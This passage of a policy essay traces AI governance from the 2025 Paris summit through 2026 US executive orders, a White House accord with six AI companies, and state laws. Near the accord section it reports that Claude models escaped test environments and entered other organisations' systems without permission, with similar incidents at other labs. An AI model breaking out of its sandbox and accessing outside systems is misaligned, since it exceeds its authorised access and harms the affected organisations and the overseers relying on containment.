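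### The statement that Washington and London did not sign

EU governments had endorsed the summit's final text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, by February 6, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). Vance spoke five days later, so his speech cannot have shaped the text.

The version of the summit statement that Canada's Prime Minister published lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. China signed, as did India, which co-chaired the summit. Others joined later, so published totals range from 60 to 64.

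The signatories set six priorities: access to AI, trustworthiness, innovation without market concentration, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. They announced a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on its effects on work. Safety comes up only in the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" and in one short paragraph on "Trust and Safety", where the signatories commended Bletchley and Seoul for advancing cooperation on safety, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". The statement contains nothing on frontier models, weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. It does not mention the *International AI Safety Report*, although the signatories supported a planned UN scientific panel on AI.

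The American refusal is harder to document, because Vance did not mention the statement in his speech. CSIS wrote that the United States "reportedly chafed" at the emphasis on multilateralism and at the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, which fits the complaint about ideology in EO 14179. France was continuing a programme it had designed in 2024, but the United States had changed its position on these subjects. In the Seoul Declaration nine months earlier, it had backed frameworks that promote "socio-cultural, linguistic, and gender diversity" and environmentally sustainable technology.

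Britain objected for different reasons. A government spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reported that Britain had also cited the "national interest". Britain signed a separate agreement on sustainable AI at the same summit, so the statement's environmental language was evidently not the obstacle.

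Some observers suspected that Prime Minister Keir Starmer did not want to side against Trump. He had reason to stay on good terms with Washington, and "national interest" is vague enough to cover that. But the stated reason was also consistent with British policy since the Bletchley summit, where Britain, as host, had made dangerous capabilities the central topic. Taken at their word, the Americans wanted less in the text about inclusion and the environment, while the British wanted more about security.

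### What followed, and what Paris had to do with it

The public-interest platform and the observatory on energy and AI came directly from the summit. The head of the International Energy Agency promised the observatory for April 10, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*. The changes of wording that followed are less closely connected to the summit.

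On February 14, three days after Vance spoke, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape* presents the renaming as Vance's shift reverberating "beyond Paris". The timing makes it doubtful that Vance's speech caused the change. Kyle also announced a new team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the interior ministry, and governments rarely arrange such things in three days. The plan was probably ready before the summit, though it may still have owed something to Trump's election, and the new name certainly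 suited his administration.

The renaming also changed the institute's work less than the new name suggests. Kyle cut everyday harms from its original remit, but the institute kept studying loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

The European Commission's decision to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive could not have been a response to Vance's speech, although it looks even more like one. The Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, which it adopted on February 11, the day of the speech, too soon for officials to have written the programme in response. It had proposed the directive in September 2022 to help people who sue over harm from an AI system, because they struggle to show how an opaque system caused their loss. Under the proposal, a court could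 have ordered the provider of a high-risk system to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that the provider's fault had caused the damage unless the provider could show otherwise.

The Commission said it withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement among governments and the European Parliament. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, denied that American pressure had influenced the decision and spoke of making Europe more competitive. Von der Leyen also emphasized competitiveness in her Paris speech, given right after Vance's. European leaders were already worried about falling behind, so the withdrawal is better evidence of a wider mood, also present at the summit, than of the summit's own influence. The AI Act remained in force.

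Paris had its clearest influence on the next summit. India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, held its own in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the "AI Impact Summit". Like France, India put development, access and economic benefit first and treated safety as one theme among several. After Paris, some European officials had told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits, given the lack of tangible results, but the series continued. The second edition of the safety report, again led by Bengio, came out on February 3, 2026, again in time to inform the leaders, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

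This time the United States signed, as did Britain and China. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and relied on voluntary, non-binding initiatives. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser and the head of the American delegation, was blunter about international rules than Vance had been in Paris, saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He wanted other countries to adopt American technology instead. The United States and India also signed a joint statement on AI, and India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and critical minerals. The Trump administration was willing to sign a summit text as long as it was non-binding and left out what the administration had disliked in Paris.

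## Was it a turn away from safety? The arguments and the later record

Commentators in early 2025 mostly agreed that American AI policy had changed, but they disagreed about whether the change was dangerous, overdue or smaller than it sounded.

### Alarm, approval and a milder view

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement the company published afterwards. He thought governments were moving too slowly, and expected AI systems to resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted the next summit to focus on AI's security risks, job disruption and keeping democracies ahead in the technology. He also wanted governments to require companies to be transparent about their safety plans, and to help outside evaluators measure dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons of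 mass destruction and models acting on their own.

Amodei blamed neither Trump nor Vance, and his first demand could have come from Vance's speech. Vance's warning about incumbents also applies to him, because Anthropic already had a safety plan and would have lost little if the law had required its rivals to publish theirs. This interest is a reason to check his argument rather than dismiss it. Fourteen months later, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model gave some support to his warning about security.

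CSIS reported that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, had urged countries not to sign the summit's final statement because it was extremely vague and lacked ambition.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the change. Its *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, written on the day of the speech, praised a "full-throated rejection" of European-style regulation and argued that heavy regulation weakens Western technology companies and lets autocratic states fill the gap. It also called Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based" and quoted phrases such as "threaten the rights of the American public". But that phrase comes from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding 2022 White House paper, not from the order Trump revoked.

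Richards (2025), a policy director at the US Chamber of Commerce, saw a "much-needed paradigm shift" and cited Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as a sign that other countries agreed. He still wanted some rules, and the Chamber favoured a risk-based approach that relied mainly on existing laws. Richards was at least as worried about bills in Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia as about anything in Europe.

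A milder view is that "safety" gave way to "security" while much of the work continued. Carvao comes close to this view, reading the US institute's new name as a shift of emphasis towards "secure innovation". In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric about existential threats, but their subtitle calls the summit "A Missed Opportunity for Global AI Governance". Amodei also called it a "missed opportunity", but because he wanted more attention to catastrophic risks.

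Anyone who says that the world turned away from AI safety in early 2025, whether in alarm or in approval, needs four things to be true:

1. A working safety regime existed before 2025.
2. Trump's revocation ended it.
3. Other governments followed.
4. Nothing comparable replaced it.

### What existed, and what the revocation ended

What Biden's officials had built fell short of a working safety regime. The largest developers had to report on their training and tests, but no official could stop a release, and the US institute tested models only by agreement with OpenAI and Anthropic. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026), described the approach as "incredibly light touch" and noted that the institute published its results for one Claude model after Anthropic had released it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, by contrast, had warned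 of tyranny worse than anything the Communists and Fascists imagined.

Masnick's account is much closer to the facts, though he omits the compulsory reports. Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) also omits them and describes Biden's push for safety as voluntary.

Trump kept the voluntary part of Biden's AI policy when he ended the compulsory part, and the voluntary part later grew. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the renamed US institute evaluate new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). The evaluations would cover cybersecurity, misuse and wider national security concerns. More leading companies had now promised the institute early access under Trump than under Biden. But under such agreements, officials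 depend on what companies choose to bring them. The institute also stopped publishing its findings soon afterwards.

### Did other governments follow?

Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute is weak evidence of a turn away from safety, because the institute went on studying loss of control. In June 2026, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues compared the main jurisdictions for the law firm Skadden in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*. They noted that the European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on providers of general-purpose models, with large penalties for breaches. In Britain, companies submit models for testing voluntarily, but Levi and colleagues thought the government's role was more firmly established there than in the American framework. More than a year after the Paris summit, Britain and the EU, America's main partners in the summit series, still had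 more oversight of AI than the United States.

By late 2026 Britain was using stronger language than it had at Bletchley. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He has been more cautious at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that he wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill.

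The United States also moved toward cooperation, though only with China and only in general terms. In September 2026, seven months after rejecting global AI governance in New Delhi, the Trump administration announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while in the Chinese account, AI was to stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such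 agreement in any written statement from the talks.

These statements bring back the fear of losing control, the part of "safety" that Vance had set aside in Paris. But no government plans to hand power to a machine, so a promise to keep humans in charge commits a government to nothing new until someone specifies what companies must do and who checks. China's own position shows the difference between such a promise and support for limits on AI. In September its foreign ministry had criticised calls to slow AI development as "fear-mongering", according to *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026).

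The third premise is mostly false. Many governments stopped using the word "safety" in titles, and France did so before Trump returned to office. But the EU kept its AI law, and Britain continued to test AI models.

### The June 2026 order

The fourth premise held up well until the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and gave access only to a small group of trusted partners. Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street's chief executives about it, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026).

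Trump was due to sign an order on such models in front of technology executives on May 21, but he cancelled the ceremony because he feared the text would weaken America's lead over China. He signed a revised version on June 2 without a ceremony. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), the earlier draft reportedly asked developers to share models for up to 90 days before release, and the final order cut this to 30 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credited the shorter period to David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, who still advises him. Sacks also kept the scheme voluntary when others in the administration wanted it to be mandatory.

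The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lets a developer ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides using classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom it and the government choose together.

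Some reports, such as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, placed the 30-day period before public release. Under the order, the period comes before release to the partners, so the public could wait longer.

| | Biden's EO 14110 (2023) | Trump's order of June 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above set amounts of training computation, and owners of very large computing clusters | Developers of models that the NSA director judges to have advanced hacking ability |
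| Is it compulsory? | Yes, under the Defense Production Act | No |
| What is shared | Reports on training, security and red-team tests | Access to the model itself |
| Which risks count | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control | Cyberattacks |

Trump's order is weaker on the second and fourth points. A company can ignore it without a penalty, and it doesn't cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen unless the model is also good at hacking. The US institute may still test for biological dangers, but under separate voluntary agreements.

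Trump's order does better than EO 14110 on what companies share. An official who reads a company's test report learns only about the attacks the company tried, while an official with access to the model can try others. The Biden administration had also obtained such access, but through the institute's agreements rather than EO 14110.

The new definition also avoids a weakness of the old one. Biden's thresholds used computing power as a stand-in for danger, whereas the NSA is to measure hacking ability directly, so a model's size would not decide whether it qualifies.

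The drawback is secrecy. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified threshold and that the public gets no chance to comment on it. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order "a step in the right direction". But he told the Associated Press that giving the NSA director so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent", because the government could use that discretion against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic.

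His concern had some basis. Scribner later reported that the Pentagon had stalled the release of Mythos, so officials could apparently delay a model even without the power to license it.

A voluntary scheme can also become hard to refuse. Levi and colleagues warned that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts or early access to other firms' models. Arnold & Porter pointed out that the order mentions no consequences for refusing, which leaves agencies room to create incentives.

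### A return to Biden's approach?

Democratic senator Mark Warner welcomed the June order but said, according to O'Brien, that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". Masnick had made a similar charge in May, when officials were still discussing a formal review of all new models. He thought Trump was rebuilding Biden's system in a "much sloppier, worse version", with intelligence agencies replacing technical standards experts. The final order gave the NSA a role, as he had predicted, but it did not give the government the power he had feared to approve or reject models.

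Representative Don Beyer, also a Democrat, had nearly the opposite complaint, according to JURIST: that companies could still release powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review". He also objected that the order gave no clear guidance on how to respond to a threat after finding it.

The administration replied that its approach was different in kind from Biden's. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasted Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's work "hand-in-hand with American industry". The administration also said on social media that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", because such overreach would chill free speech and innovation.

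The White House is right about the legal form, since Biden required reports and Trump has made nothing mandatory. But its emphasis on licensing is misleading. The June order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, though Biden's order had not required any of these either.

Warner is right that the administration had rediscovered a need, but "redo" is too strong because the reporting duty is still gone. Levi and colleagues make a better comparison when they describe the June framework as a continuation of Biden's approach in 2023, before EO 14110, when he persuaded leading developers to promise to test their systems before release. In their view, that approach is now aimed at cybersecurity and national security.

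### September 2026: dismissals and an accord

Trump did not describe his policy as a return to safety. Over the weekend of September 12 and 13, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed that AI was becoming powerful so quickly that humans might lose the ability to understand and monitor it. Their warnings prompted calls for a slowdown. Trump blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen, according to *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026).

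On September 14, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that he also blamed a "SICK conspiracy" for efforts to limit the technology. He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. Existing criminal law covers hacking with AI, and the June order directs prosecutors to give such cases priority. But prosecution comes after an attack and does not establish which tests a developer must run beforehand.

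Vance returned to his argument from Paris about incumbents. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) quoted him as feeling "a little bit weird" about companies "begging the government to regulate them", which he compared to a Trojan horse. He did not explain what the companies hoped to gain. He also said that the administration wanted to "regulate smartly" and that Congress and the White House should ideally agree on any rules. In the Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026), he criticised developers for demanding governance while continuing to build advanced systems. The charge of inconsistency is reasonable, but a company that fears a race may sincerely want rules that also bind its rivals.

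Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the title, "super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories accepted four layers of control:

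- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The first layer covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also includes a request that companies make sure their models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed their own incidents. With the accord, Trump endorsed a commitment about AI systems that act against their makers' intentions, a danger that neither EO 14179 nor Vance's Paris speech had mentioned.

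The accord is weak as law. It created no new regulatory requirement, and Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. The signatories could disagree about what they had signed because the accord mentions possible future laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord is stronger on outside checking than the promises companies made in Seoul, but its four layers include no counterpart to the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks a company cannot reduce.

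After the White House meeting that day, Vance said that many Americans imagined AI as Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and that this was "just not gonna happen". IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) also reported that he called hacking "the most obvious negative use case" of frontier models, a concession he had not made in Paris. He preferred to rely on competition and existing product liability law, and to add rules only if those failed.

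Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but a victim of a cyberattack may struggle to show which model the attackers used. Liability also works badly for a disaster so large that no company could pay for the damage.

The accord got its first deadlines in December. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls, which will determine what the auditors check, are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the hiring deadline.

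Binding American rules have come from the states. Pillsbury, another law firm, noted in June that New York and California had passed laws on frontier models. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours. These laws are the closest replacement for Biden's reporting duty, and they go further in some respects, because the frameworks are public and companies must report accidents as well as tests.

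State AI laws may not last in their present form. Ropes & Gray noted that Trump had ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state regulation of AI, and Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override some state laws.
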